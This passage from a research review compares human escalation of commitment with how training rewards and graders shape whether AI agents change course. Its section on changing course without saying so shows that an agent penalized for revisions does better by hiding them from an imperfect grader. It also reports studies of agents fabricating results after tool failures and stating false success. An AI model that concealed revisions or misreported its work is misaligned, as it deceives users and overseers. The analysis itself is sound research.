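Supervised fine-tuning can make changes of course rarer without any penalty. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on physics problems by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, and another to imitate a larger model's solutions to the same problems. They kept only the solutions with correct final answers for the second copy to imitate. They collected 100 attempts at each of 80 new problems and counted phrases such as "Wait, no" and "Let me recalculate".

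| | Original model | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracks per attempt | 24.2 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
| In correct attempts | 12.9 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| In wrong attempts | 31.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |
| Tokens per attempt | 7,148 | 7,136 | 8,361 |

Woodward and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning shifted the model's backtracking towards problems it could solve. Some of this shift may have occurred because the model solved more problems after training. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 54%, so its correct attempts probably included harder problems, which take longer and involve more backtracking. This can't explain why backtracking fell after supervised fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model solved even more problems (58%) yet backtracked less in both correct and wrong attempts.

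The fine-tuned model's wrong attempts look most like escalation. They were a third longer than the original model's but contained 37% fewer backtracks. The model may have continued with mistaken derivations that the original would have abandoned, although the study didn't follow individual approaches to check. It may also have learned to correct itself in phrases that weren't on the researchers' list. The fine-tuned model did worse than the reinforcement-learning copy on problems adapted from textbooks and research papers, scoring 10.1% against 14.4% on the textbook problems. Reduced self-correction is one possible reason.

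The solutions the smaller model imitated still contained the larger model's detours. Other developers filter more strictly. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) examined agents that work by typing commands. Removing every successful run that contained an error message cut the training set from 8,100 runs to 1,700. Performance fell by more than 5% with runs from three of four teacher models and by 1.5% with runs from the fourth. The smaller training set could explain these losses. In a comparison of successful runs on the same tasks, the longest contained more errors than the shortest and were worse training material.

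Agents seem to benefit from learning to recover from errors without learning to make them. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), a study of agents that analyse satellite images, found that training on examples with failures and recoveries led to fewer errors than training on flawless ones. The agents did better still when training kept the failed actions visible to the model but did not teach it to produce them. *PivotOPD* (2026) started ALFWorld agents at 72 points, each just after a serious mistake. An agent trained on recoveries recovered about nine times as often as the original model, and more often than an agent trained only to avoid mistakes.

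Failed runs are less useful when they are added to training data without selection. When Xie and colleagues added failed runs to their robot training data and labelled them as failures, the models seemed to learn little from them. Failed runs can still contain good decisions, which a filter that keeps only successes discards. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) describes an expert model that went "Back" after a harmful action and started a new search but still failed the task.

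*First Try Matters* (2025) found that training on solutions with more reflection raised accuracy mainly by improving the model's first answer, not by teaching it to fix wrong ones. Lower accuracy after training on examples with less self-correction therefore doesn't prove that a model has become worse at changing course.

### Graders and visible corrections

Some training methods use a second model to grade each step of a solution. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that many of these graders were built on the assumption that an error carries through to the end of the solution. That assumption fails when a later step corrects the error. According to *Beyond the First Error* (2025), the usual labels stop at the first wrong step, so they don't record any correction after it.

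Giving partial credit for wrong answers can penalize revision. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier reward that gives a wrong answer a higher score when a larger share of its steps come before the first error. If the first six steps of a ten-step solution are correct, the share is 0.6. If the model notices the error and spends five more steps trying to repair it, but still gets the answer wrong, the share falls to 0.4. A successful repair earns full marks, so the reward only discourages attempts that might fail.

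*Beyond the First Error* proposes marking a step as correct if it fixes an earlier mistake or starts a sound new approach. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) goes further and rewards reflection that judges the previous step accurately and suggests a correction. It also penalizes saying that something is wrong without offering guidance. This penalty may suit mathematics problems with known answers, but an agent whose task is impossible may have nothing better to suggest.

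Woodward and colleagues asked a strong language model to find the errors in a physics model's full solutions. In long solutions, the grader often blamed mistakes in approaches that the physics model had already abandoned. The researchers solved this by deleting the abandoned parts before grading, but didn't report how often the grader made this mistake. They were diagnosing wrong answers, not assigning rewards, but a similar grader used in training could penalize a model for errors it had already corrected.

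Direct evidence on whether graders mark down hedging or admitted failure is harder to find. Models tend to sound confident. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no expression of uncertainty, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models favour decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. Graders who prefer confident answers could produce this habit, but so could imitation of confident human writing, and neither paper tested graders. People often trust those who stick with a decision, so a similar bias in human graders is plausible.

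An outcome reward can discourage admitting failure even without such a bias. An agent that reports failure scores zero, while one that falsely claims success scores zero if the checker catches it and 1 otherwise. The false claim therefore never scores lower than the admission and sometimes scores higher.

### Changing course without saying so

An agent can respond to a revision penalty by hiding the revision. Suppose a grader deducts c for every change of course it detects, and it detects an unannounced change with probability d. Announcing a change lowers the reward by c, while hiding it lowers the reward by d × c on average. In the chest game, switching to the hammer after two failures was worth 0.22 more than staying with the key, so a penalty of 0.3 is enough to prevent an announced switch. But if the grader misses half of the unannounced switches, the expected penalty for hiding one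 is only 0.15, and the agent does best to switch without mentioning it.

A silent switch may get the task done, but it can mislead a user who approved the original plan or colleagues who are relying on it. It also makes the effect of training harder to measure. A fall in phrases such as "wait" or "let me recalculate" could mean that a model revises less or that it revises just as often without writing it down, and counting the phrases can't distinguish the two. The model that Cui and Ye studied changed its answers with no written trace. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that planning words became less common during their training because planning became more implicit.

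False reports of success are easier to detect, because researchers can compare the report with what the tools returned. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports on 2,100 runs with deliberate tool faults. Depending on the model, between 6% and 26% of runs ended with a specific wrong answer stated as fact. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The correct figure was $48,750. When the tool instead returned a "permission denied" error, agents reported failure 78% of the time.

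*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly found that agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, but were honest when the software told them plainly that the tool had failed. Adding one sentence to the instructions to give agents a way to report failure cut dishonest answers to about a tenth. These results suggest that many false reports occur because agents don't recognize a failure or don't know how to report it, rather than because training gave them an incentive to hide it.

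Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, tested agents' reports on 100 tasks in which a necessary tool had already failed. A policy based on the evidence required for each claim was associated with a fall in responses containing invented details, from 28.3% to 0.8%, and a rise in useful responses, from 74.9% to 98.8%.

None of these three studies varied a training penalty, so they can't show whether penalizing revision makes false reports more common. The two-copy comparison described earlier could show this if researchers also checked each copy's account of its work against the actions it took.

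## What makes people escalate in experiments

Psychologists can't train two copies of the same person, so they compare similar people in slightly different situations. Their experiments point to several causes of escalation. Some depend on a person's wish to feel or look competent, while others could affect anything that learns from results.

### Staw's experiment

In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, business students played a senior executive at a company whose profits were falling. After reading ten years of sales and profit figures, each student had to give all of an extra $10 million for research and development to one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. The story then moved ahead five years. Half the students learned that their division had returned to profit while the other had sunk further into loss, and the rest learned the opposite. All the students then divided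 another $20 million between the divisions in any proportion they liked.

Staw also varied who was responsible for the first decision. Some students made both decisions, while others read that a previous executive had made the first one. Many researchers have reused this design, including Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), who gave the task to a language model in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*.

*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports Staw's figures for the students who made both funding decisions. These students put 64.8% of the new money (about $13.0 million) into their original division after bad results, compared with 46.0% ($9.2 million) after good results. The difference was smaller among students who had taken over from someone else.

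Staw's explanation is known as self-justification. People like to think of themselves as competent, and a failed decision conflicts with that view. As *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) describes it, people reduce the conflict by investing more, hoping to prove that they were right all along. Someone who didn't make the first decision has nothing to prove, so the theory predicts less escalation.

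But the experiment can't show that anyone made a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students didn't have enough information to work out which division was the better investment. Five years of losses might mean that further research is hopeless, or that the division needs it most. The effect of responsibility is more informative, because the expected returns were the same no matter who had made the first decision.

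Wallis and Wallis, in *Descriptive Asymmetries In Evaluative vs Non-Evaluative Framing of The Dollar Auction*, credit Schulz-Hardt and colleagues with identifying a flaw even in that comparison. Students who made the first decision picked the division they preferred, but some of those who took over would have preferred the other division from the start. The responsible students may therefore have invested more because they still believed their original reasons, rather than to defend themselves. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation but neither was necessary for it.

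Schultze and colleagues (2012) found that participants responsible for the first decision judged the information they gathered in a way that favoured reinvesting, and this bias explained part of their higher investment. They didn't search selectively for information that supported their decision.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Armstrong and colleagues obtained Staw's case materials and changed the decision from research to advertising or product design. All 365 subjects made both the initial and the follow-up decision, as in the condition where Staw had found the most escalation. Some received five years of results and others five quarters.

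| Decision and subjects | Reinvested after bad results | Reinvested after good results |
|---|---|---|
| Staw's responsible students | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising, five years, MBA students | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, five years, undergraduates | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, five quarters, undergraduates | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, five years, New Zealand students | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| Advertising, five quarters, New Zealand students | 58.1% | 54.2% |
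| Product design, five years, New Zealand students | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design, five quarters, New Zealand students | 47.5% | 56.3% |

In five of the seven new comparisons, subjects invested less after bad results than after good ones. The average difference was small, with 54.1% invested after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. The change in the type of decision may not explain the lack of escalation, since Singer and Singer had already repeated Staw's bad-results condition with research spending, and their 96 subjects reinvested 46%.

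*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) repeated all four of Staw's conditions with Polish speakers and analysed data from 365 of them. Participants gave more to a division that had done well, and whether they had chosen the division themselves made no detectable difference. The sample gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.26 standard deviations between its two halves. For the most important comparison, between participants who had and had not chosen a division that then did badly, the same calculation gives about 0.37. The study could easily have missed an effect smaller than that, but probably not a large one.

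The researchers also left out a step in which Staw had the students who were responsible for the first choice write down their reasons for it. They argued that writing reasons could improve people's memory of the case and so confuse the results. Writing reasons might also help make people feel committed, in which case the replication tested a weaker form of responsibility.

Other attempts have been more favourable to Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that people responded differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the original investment. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for his findings on responsibility. FORRT's public record of replications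 lists a 2022 attempt by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt to replicate *Knee-deep in the big muddy* as mixed. Responsibility probably does increase escalation in some settings, but the effect is less reliable than its fame suggests.

### Sunk costs and the wish to avoid waste

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested whether past spending affects behaviour outside the laboratory. They sold season tickets to the first 60 people who came to a university theater's ticket window, randomly charging each person $15, $13 or $8. After dropping six people who had bought as couples, they counted how many tickets each price group used.

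| Price paid | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

People who paid full price for a season of plays used more tickets in the first half of the season than people who got a $2 or $7 discount, although all three groups could expect to enjoy the plays equally. This evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests, because the groups had only 17 to 19 people each and the differences were statistically significant only in a one-sided test. Price had no significant effect over the whole season. The $2 discount also lowered attendance as much as the $7 discount did, which is odd if attendance depends on how much people have spent. Perhaps any discount made the plays seem less valuable.

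In another test, students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin for the same weekend. They expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, but 33 of 61 chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer attributed this to the larger sunk cost. They then told other students to imagine winning a free trip to either destination, and 44 of 86 chose Michigan. A sunk cost can't explain that choice, because these students had paid nothing, and whatever led them to choose Michigan could also explain much of the original result. Perhaps a higher price suggested a better trip. When the researchers gave the original question to 181 more students, only a third chose Michigan.

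Their best-known scenario produced a much larger effect. Students imagined running an airline that had spent $10 million on a plane that radar couldn't detect. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) chose to spend the last 10% of the budget. When the company had not yet spent anything and an employee suggested building such a plane for $1 million, 10 of 60 (17%) agreed.

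Arkes and Blumer thought people escalate because stopping would mean admitting that they had wasted money. They asked students to imagine having two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, when they could eat only one. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and two chose the $3 one. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a replication of later work by Arkes, succeeded in two of three studies and supports the idea that people avoid waste even at their own expense.

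The desire to avoid waste can also make people refuse to spend. In another scenario, the owner of a printing company could buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. When the owner had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77% of students agreed to buy the press, but only 53% did when the owner had just spent the same amount on a different press. A second press would have made the first purchase look wasteful, so some students passed up the better machine. They escalated by staying with the current equipment without putting more money into it.

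Sunk-cost effects are less consistent when people make real choices. Friedman and colleagues (2007) found only small and erratic effects in a computer game where people dug for treasure on islands that had been cheap or expensive to reach. Białek and colleagues also describe a 2020 study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, whose participants showed a sunk-cost effect in written scenarios but the reverse in a task that measured their behaviour. Because the same people did both, differences between samples can't explain the reversal. The written scenarios may capture what people think a sensible manager would do more than what they would do themselves.

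Studies of effort have had equally mixed results. According to Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), several direct attempts failed to replicate an earlier finding that mental work creates a sunk-cost effect. This matters for comparisons with AI agents, which mostly spend steps and computing time on a task, not their own money.

### Nearness to completion

In the airline story, the company had both spent a lot of money and nearly finished the plane, so either could explain why people chose to continue. Conlon and Garland (1993) varied spending and completion separately, and found that people were more willing to continue when a project was closer to completion. The amount already spent had little effect.

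People often have good reason to finish what they have nearly completed, as the studio with the half-made film did. A nearly finished plane is also better evidence that the company can build one than an employee's suggestion. Students given the scenario put the nearly finished plane's chance of financial success at 41%, compared with 34% for one not yet started. Arkes and Blumer call the higher figure inflated, but part of the difference could be a reasonable response to how much had been built.

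Arkes and Blumer intended the rival's better plane to make finishing the project a mistake, but they didn't say in the scenario how much money a second-best plane would earn.

### Losses and risk

Another explanation comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. It holds that people measure outcomes from a reference point, and that each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Arkes and Blumer illustrate it with two friends who have tickets to a football game, one free and the other bought for $12, when a snowstorm begins.

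Suppose that losing x dollars feels like −√x, and that sitting through the storm is as bad as losing $4. For the friend with the free ticket, the storm feels like −2. If the game is worth +2, this friend doesn't mind whether they go. For the friend who paid, going is worth

2 − √(12 + 4) = −2,

and staying home is worth −√12, or about −3.5. This friend prefers to go, because the storm adds only about 0.5 to the loss they already feel. The explanation requires them to keep counting the $12 as a loss. If they accepted that the money was gone and started again from zero, the two friends would make the same choice.

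The theory also predicts that people who have lost money will take risks to win it back. Arkes and Blumer cite a finding that bets on unlikely winners are most popular in the last horse race of the day, when many gamblers are behind. Whyte (1986) used the same reasoning to reinterpret Staw's results. In the account that Wallis and Wallis quote, good results make the next decision seem like a choice between gains, which makes people cautious, while bad results make it seem like a choice between losses. Whyte's explanation does not require self-justification, but it does not easily explain why responsibility should matter, unless people feel losses more when they caused them. Davis and Bobko (1986) found that responsibility had no effect when the results were presented positively, which suggests that the two causes may work together.

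### Unclear feedback and lost information

Bowen (1987) argued that many supposed escalation errors are responses to unclear evidence. If the feedback doesn't show whether a project has failed, a person may reasonably invest more to find out. Armstrong and colleagues' subjects did find the task unclear. In one experiment, 31% said they didn't have enough information to decide, and in another, 61% wanted more information.

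If unclear evidence causes escalation, people should persist more when they have had less time to see results. In the two advertising experiments, subjects who saw bad results over five quarters reinvested more (64.3% and 58.1%) than those who saw them over five years (55.5% and 49.8%), as expected. But the effect of bad news relative to good news did not differ significantly between the two periods, even when the researchers combined the experiments. The combined test had a 96% chance of detecting a large effect but only a 22% chance of detecting a small one.

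McAfee and colleagues (2010) argue that people may be rational to take past spending into account, because it can indicate how promising a project is, affect their reputation, or leave them too little money or time to start again. For example, after someone has waited 20 minutes for a bus, it may be more likely to arrive in the next five than it was at the start, so continuing to wait can be sensible even though the 20 minutes can't be recovered. But the same wait could also suggest that the service has stopped running, which would be a reason to leave.

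Baliga and Ely (2011) suggest that people can use sunk costs to infer reasons they have forgotten. An investor who starts projects only when the expected return is higher than the cost may later remember the cost but not the forecast. An $8 million investment implies a forecast above $8 million, while a $1 million investment implies only a forecast above $1 million. Without better information, the investor should be more willing to finish the more expensive project. In their experiment, participants who could remember the original information were less willing to continue after spending more. When the researchers limited what participants could remember, the effect reversed.

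This rule is reasonable only while the original forecast is still relevant. If new evidence shows that the forecast was wrong, the size of the investment is a poor guide to what the project is worth now.

### What the combined studies show

Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) conducted a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies. On average, people escalated more when they had already spent more money or time, when the project was closer to completion, and when they were responsible for the first decision. Threats to a person's self-image, a stated preference for the original choice and uncertainty about the decision also increased escalation. People escalated less when they had information about what else the money could be used for, when they searched for more information, when they expected to regret the decision, and when the results were described positively.

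The meta-analysis therefore supports all the main explanations to some extent, but it can't fully separate them because many of the original experiments changed several things at once. The airline scenario, for instance, counts as evidence about sunk costs even though the project was also nearly complete. The average effects in published studies may also be too high if researchers were less likely to publish experiments that found nothing. Later failures to replicate Staw's result make it a serious possibility that the effect of responsibility is overestimated in this way.

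### Which causes need a self to protect

People who escalate to justify themselves care about having been right, and others escalate to keep a job or a reputation. These causes would apply to a language-model agent only if it had learned to imitate them from human writing, or if training had given it some other reason to defend its earlier choices.

Sunk-cost effects don't seem to depend entirely on self-protection. Arkes and Blumer rewrote the airline scenario so that students were advising another company, called Acme. 64% recommended finishing the plane, compared with 5% who recommended starting one. That 58-percentage-point gap was nearly as large as the 69-point gap when students imagined running the company themselves. Białek and colleagues describe a similar result by Olivola (2018), in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake if another person had put time, effort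 and money into it. The cake result might reflect politeness, which can't easily explain the advice to Acme.

Unclear feedback, lost information and nearness to completion could affect any agent that estimates the value of continuing. When software shortens an AI agent's transcript, the agent might keep a record of its past work but lose the reasons for it, like Baliga and Ely's forgetful investor. Prospect theory's explanation also doesn't require pride, but it does require that further losses matter less and less to the agent. A training reward can accidentally create a similar effect. For example, the length penalty that applied only to correct answers made an agent need better odds to switch after it had already written a lot.

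Persistence can also come from experience. *A learning-based explanation of escalation of commitment, sunk cost, and entrapment* describes an experiment in which five groups of people made a series of investments. The groups differed only in their pattern of gains and losses. Then every investment began to lose money, and only one group escalated and persisted. The experiment drew on a theory of animal learning, which holds that an animal often rewarded just after a run of failures learns to treat failure as a sign to keep going. An AI agent could learn the same thing if nearly all of its training tasks have a solution, because it only earns a reward after several failures when it has kept trying.

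## What happens when people are penalized for changing course

People who change course can lose a job, an election or the trust of others. These losses are the closest human parallel to a revision penalty, because fear of them can make a person persist even when switching would be better for everyone else. Psychologists have varied these losses in experiments, and economists have worked out when they give a sensible person reason to continue a failing project.

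### Insecure jobs and critical superiors

*The Trapped Administrator* (Fox and Staw, 1979) adapted the funding exercise from Staw's original experiment. This time every student had made the first decision and received bad news. The researchers varied what the students stood to lose personally.

Some students read that they had been promoted to a temporary trial position, and others that they held a permanent position in which this task had little bearing on their job. Separately, some read that their superiors strongly supported the course they had first recommended, and others that their superiors were highly critical of it.

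Students in insecure jobs committed more to the failing course than those in secure jobs, and students with critical superiors committed more than those with supportive ones. The two effects seemed to add together without strengthening each other. *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action*, Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti's summary of Staw's 1981 review, reports that students under both pressures were the most likely to escalate.

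Neither pressure changed what the investment could earn for the company, so the difference came from the students' own positions. But an employer who dismisses managers for bad results punishes failure, whatever the manager decides next. Job insecurity discourages switching only if the manager's job depends on the original choice succeeding. Suppose a manager keeps the job only if the first division recovers, which has a 30% chance of happening with more money and no chance without it. By switching, the manager gives up a 30% chance of keeping the job, even if the other division is a much better investment. A manager judged on the whole company's profits would not face that loss.

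Conlon and Wolf (1980) found that scrutiny from superiors doesn't always make people more likely to persist with a failing project. They varied how closely superiors would scrutinize a student's decisions, and whether the failure had an outside cause or came from a lasting problem within the project. Under close scrutiny, students invested the most when the cause was external and the least when it was internal. A lasting internal problem may have given them a reason to stop that they could defend to their superiors.

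### How observers judge people who switch

Staw and Ross (1980) asked people to rate administrators who either kept to one policy or changed policies until one worked. According to Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti, people gave the highest ratings to the administrator who kept to one policy and eventually succeeded, which they call a "hero effect". An administrator who found a successful policy by experimenting received less credit. If observers judge this way, a leader whose policy is failing has a reason to keep it and hope it eventually works.

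Umphres (2020) found that observers rated people who continued after a prior investment as more competent, warm and confident than people who stopped. Without a prior investment, the pattern reversed, so observers were giving credit for continuing something already begun, not just for being willing to spend money.

In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) asked whether observers also trust such people more. Their 429 participants read a version of the airline story in which the chief executive either finished the inferior product or stopped, with roughly half assigned to each version.

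| Average rating of the executive | Finished the product | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 4.10 | 3.77 |
| Benevolence | 3.65 | 3.35 |
| Ability | 4.13 | 3.97 |
| Humorousness | 2.97 | 2.76 |

The gap in ability was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers included humorousness to check whether participants just had a better general impression of the executive who continued, and to some extent they did. The gaps in integrity and benevolence were not significantly larger than the gap in humorousness, though they were larger than the gap in ability.

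A second experiment, with 602 participants, measured trust by how much money observers sent to another person. Each observer received a small bonus and could send any part of it. Observers were told that the other person would receive three times that amount and decide how much to return. They sent an average of 60% of the bonus to someone who had chosen to finish the product and 47% to someone who had chosen to stop. The researchers had invented the other person and randomly assigned which choice each observer was told about, so the choice caused the difference.

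These figures allow a rough estimate of the penalty for stopping. Once tripled, the two amounts are 180% and 141% of the observer's bonus. Someone who returns 31% either way keeps 124% after choosing to finish and 97% after choosing to stop, so stopping costs that person about 27% of the observer's bonus. The bonuses were small and the two people met only once, so the penalty in a long working relationship could be quite different.

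The extra trust was partly deserved. In a third experiment, 1,589 participants made the product decision themselves and then chose how much money to return. Those who finished the product returned 35% of the tripled amount on average, and those who stopped returned 31%. An observer who sent a dollar would have got back about $1.05 from the first group and $0.93 from the second. The difference was small, and the experiment doesn't show that continuing made anyone more trustworthy.

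This experiment was partly meant to test whether people escalate to look good to others. Some participants knew that the observer would see their product decision and might send more or less money because of it, while others knew that the decision would stay private. Being observed had no detectable effect on how many chose to finish. The odds of finishing were 5% higher when the decision was public, with a margin of error from 16% lower to 32% higher, so a large effect is unlikely.

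Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed other people's judgments so thoroughly that they follow them even when no one is watching. If so, they resemble an agent that keeps a habit from training after the reward is gone. The result is equally consistent with people finishing the product for reasons unrelated to reputation, such as a dislike of waste. Experimenters can't separate these explanations, because they would need people who had grown up without such judgments.

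### Why stopping can damage a reputation

Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989) proposed that escalation could come from concern for reputation combined with private information. A manager who knows more than the owner may keep a project the owner would end, because abandoning it would reveal a poor first choice, as in Camerer and Weber's example.

Dur (1999), in *Why Do Policy Makers Stick to Inefficient Decisions?*, applies the same logic to a politician and voters. For example, a mayor introduces a policy, learns privately whether it has succeeded, and then decides whether to continue or repeal it. Voters see her decision but not the result, and then choose between her and an opponent based on who seems more likely to be competent, meaning more likely to design a policy that works.

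Suppose that half of all mayors are competent, and that a competent mayor's policies succeed 80% of the time and an incompetent one's 40%. If voters expect mayors to repeal every failure, a repeal tells them that the policy failed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the mayor is competent falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%.

If the mayor continues the policy, voters infer that it succeeded, and the probability rises to 67%. If voters instead expect mayors to continue every policy, they learn nothing when she continues, and the probability stays at 50%. Dur assumes that an unexpected repeal would still convince voters that the policy had failed.

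Suppose also, for simplicity, that the opponent's probability of being competent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The mayor's chance of re-election then equals the voters' estimate of the probability that she is competent.

| What voters expect of mayors | Chance of re-election if she continues | If she repeals | Loss from repealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| They repeal every failure | 67% | 25% | 42 points |
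| They never repeal | 50% | 25% | 25 points |

Let B be the value of re-election to the mayor and h the harm, as she values it, from leaving the failed policy in place. She always repeals the policy if h is more than 0.42B and never does if h is less than 0.25B, and voters are right to expect this in each case. Between these limits, she gains by continuing the policy if voters expect her to repeal failures, and by repealing it if they expect her never to repeal. Neither expectation can be correct, so the only stable outcome is for her to repeal some failures and continue others. With h at 0.3B, she would continue 58% of failed policies.

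The result depends on the private information. If voters already knew that the policy had failed, they would put her chance of being competent at 25% whatever she did next. The failure would hurt her reputation, but repealing the policy would not hurt it further, so she would repeal it.

Partial information can make her more likely to persist with a failed policy if it is wrong, and less likely if it is right. Suppose voters expect her never to repeal and see a public report that is right 80% of the time. If the report wrongly describes the failed policy as a success, their estimate of her competence rises to 61%, and repealing would lose her 36 points instead of 25. If the report correctly describes it as a failure, their estimate has already fallen to 36%, and repealing would lose her only 11 points.

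The reputation model explains some human escalation, but not all of the distrust that Dorison and colleagues measured. Their observers knew that a competitor had launched a better product, so the executive could not have hidden the problem by finishing the inferior one. They still trusted the executive less for stopping, and they mainly doubted the executive's integrity and benevolence, whereas the model depends on judgments of ability. People seem to value consistency for its own sake, as well as using it to judge competence.

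### When the news is only moderately bad

In Dur's model, the mayor knows for certain that the policy has failed, whereas Bhaskar and Thomas consider a leader who has seen discouraging but inconclusive evidence. People eventually learn whether the project was worthwhile only if the leader continues it. If the leader cancels it, the public knows only that the leader's private evidence was bad enough to justify cancelling.

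Suppose leaders' private estimates of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and everyone knows that leaders cancel projects they rate below 40%. The public will assume that a cancelled project had, on average, a 20% chance of success. A leader who cancels at 39% therefore looks as if they had rated the project much lower than they did. If they continue instead, they have a 39% chance of being completely vindicated.

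The penalty for cancelling also grows with how stubborn the public expects leaders to be, which encourages leaders to be stubborn. If the public expects leaders to cancel only below 20%, it will put a cancelled project's chance at 10%, and the leader at 39% has even more to lose by stopping. Bhaskar and Thomas show that a reputation for overconfidence has a similar effect. The public assumes that only terrible news could have changed an overconfident leader's mind, so stopping is more damaging even for a leader who isn't actually overconfident.

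A concern for reputation doesn't always delay stopping, however. *Career Concerns and Policy Intransigence* (Thomas, 2014) shows that a decision-maker with private information can still stop at the right time under many assumptions about how that information arrives. Better private information can even improve the timing, although it widens the gap between what the decision-maker and the public know.

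Reputation can also encourage people to change course. In a model by Shaver (2024), voters reward politicians who revise a policy, and a modest desire for re-election makes politicians revise more often than they otherwise would. A stronger desire for re-election makes them keep the old policy when the new evidence is moderate and make large revisions when it is extreme, because small revisions suggest incompetence. Reputation can therefore discourage or encourage a change of course, depending on what the audience takes the change to mean.

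### Experiments with private information

Harrison and Harrell (1993), in *Impact of Adverse Selection on Managers Project Evaluation Decisions*, tested this kind of explanation in a decision-making experiment. They drew on agency theory, the branch of economics that studies what happens when an owner relies on a manager whose interests differ. The theory predicts that managers will continue failing projects when they have both private information and an incentive to shirk, meaning something to gain by acting against the owner's interest. The results supported this prediction.

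Later experiments had similar results. *Managers' Adverse Selection in Resource Allocation* (2003) found that people with private information or an incentive to shirk were more inclined to continue losing projects or choose less profitable ones, and that a variable pay scheme reduced this tendency. *Impact of Adverse Selection and Risk Propensity on Managers' Project Evaluation Decisions* (2012), a partial replication with 146 participants, had results consistent with the earlier work.

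Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009), in *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena*, found that a difference in information between the parties was a key influence on when escalation occurred. They point out that an organization can change who knows what but can't easily change a manager's personality. Two of the three had helped propose the reputation model twenty years earlier.

This evidence is more consistent than the evidence on personal responsibility, though it addresses an easier question. When an experimenter gives people something to gain from continuing and a way to do so unnoticed, we should expect many of them to continue. The experiments show that such incentives are enough to cause persistence, but not how much of the escalation in ordinary companies comes from managers protecting their reputations.

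### Bad news that doesn't reach the top

Executives often depend on subordinates to tell them that a project is failing, but subordinates may have their own reasons to keep that information to themselves. Smith and Keil (2003) developed a theoretical model of this reluctance in troubled software projects.

The London Stock Exchange's Taurus project, an attempt to computerize share settlement, is a well-known example. According to *the abilene paradox of escalation* (2004), a blog post, the exchange's chief executive wanted to end the project but kept hearing that everything was fine. He cancelled it and resigned the next day. The post suggests that people outside a project's inner circle often keep supporting it to please those inside. A resignation like this could teach other managers that whoever stops a failing project takes the blame, although the executive may have had to leave however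 the project ended.

Slight reluctance to report bad news can add up in a hierarchy. If a report of bad news must pass through four people who each pass it on 80% of the time, it reaches the top only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). An executive who thought the project had an even chance of failing, and who then hears no bad news, should still put the chance of failure at 37%. An executive who takes the silence to mean that all is well will continue funding the project, even without wanting to escalate commitment.

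Caldwell and O'Reilly (1982) found some laboratory evidence of this kind of concealment. They adapted Staw's experiment to look at how people handled information about a failure instead of how much they invested. People who habitually adjust their behaviour to the impression they make on others were more likely to manipulate the information. A penalty on changing course can therefore affect what people tell others as well as whether they stop, and concealment can keep a project going even when the person at the top is willing to stop it.

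### How far the parallel with training goes

Once voters' expectations are fixed, the mayor faces the same calculation as the agent with the key and the hammer. She compares the benefit of switching with a loss that occurs only if she switches. An agent trained with an equal deduction for switching should learn the same policy even without any concern for its reputation, because the deduction alone discourages switching. This part of the human evidence transfers most directly to AI agents.

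The size of the penalty people face for changing course depends on what their audience already knows. Voters lower their opinion of the mayor because repealing a policy gives them new information, and their opinion falls less when they already know about the failure. Openness about failures can therefore remove the mayor's reason to persist. It would not change the agent's deduction, which is written into the training reward and stays the same however much the developer knows.

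The difference is smaller when a person or another model grades the agent's work, because a grader might treat a change of plan as a sign of poor judgment, as voters do, or simply prefer consistency, as Dorison and colleagues' observers did. Researchers could test for this by showing graders two pieces of work with the same outcome and the same evidence along the way, only one of which includes a justified change of course, and comparing the scores.

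Job insecurity has a weaker counterpart in AI agents. The students in Fox and Staw's experiment could imagine losing a position, and this affected their choice. Training can change an agent's behaviour without the agent anticipating any loss. An agent might still imitate people in insecure jobs when its instructions describe a similar situation, whether or not its training included a revision penalty.

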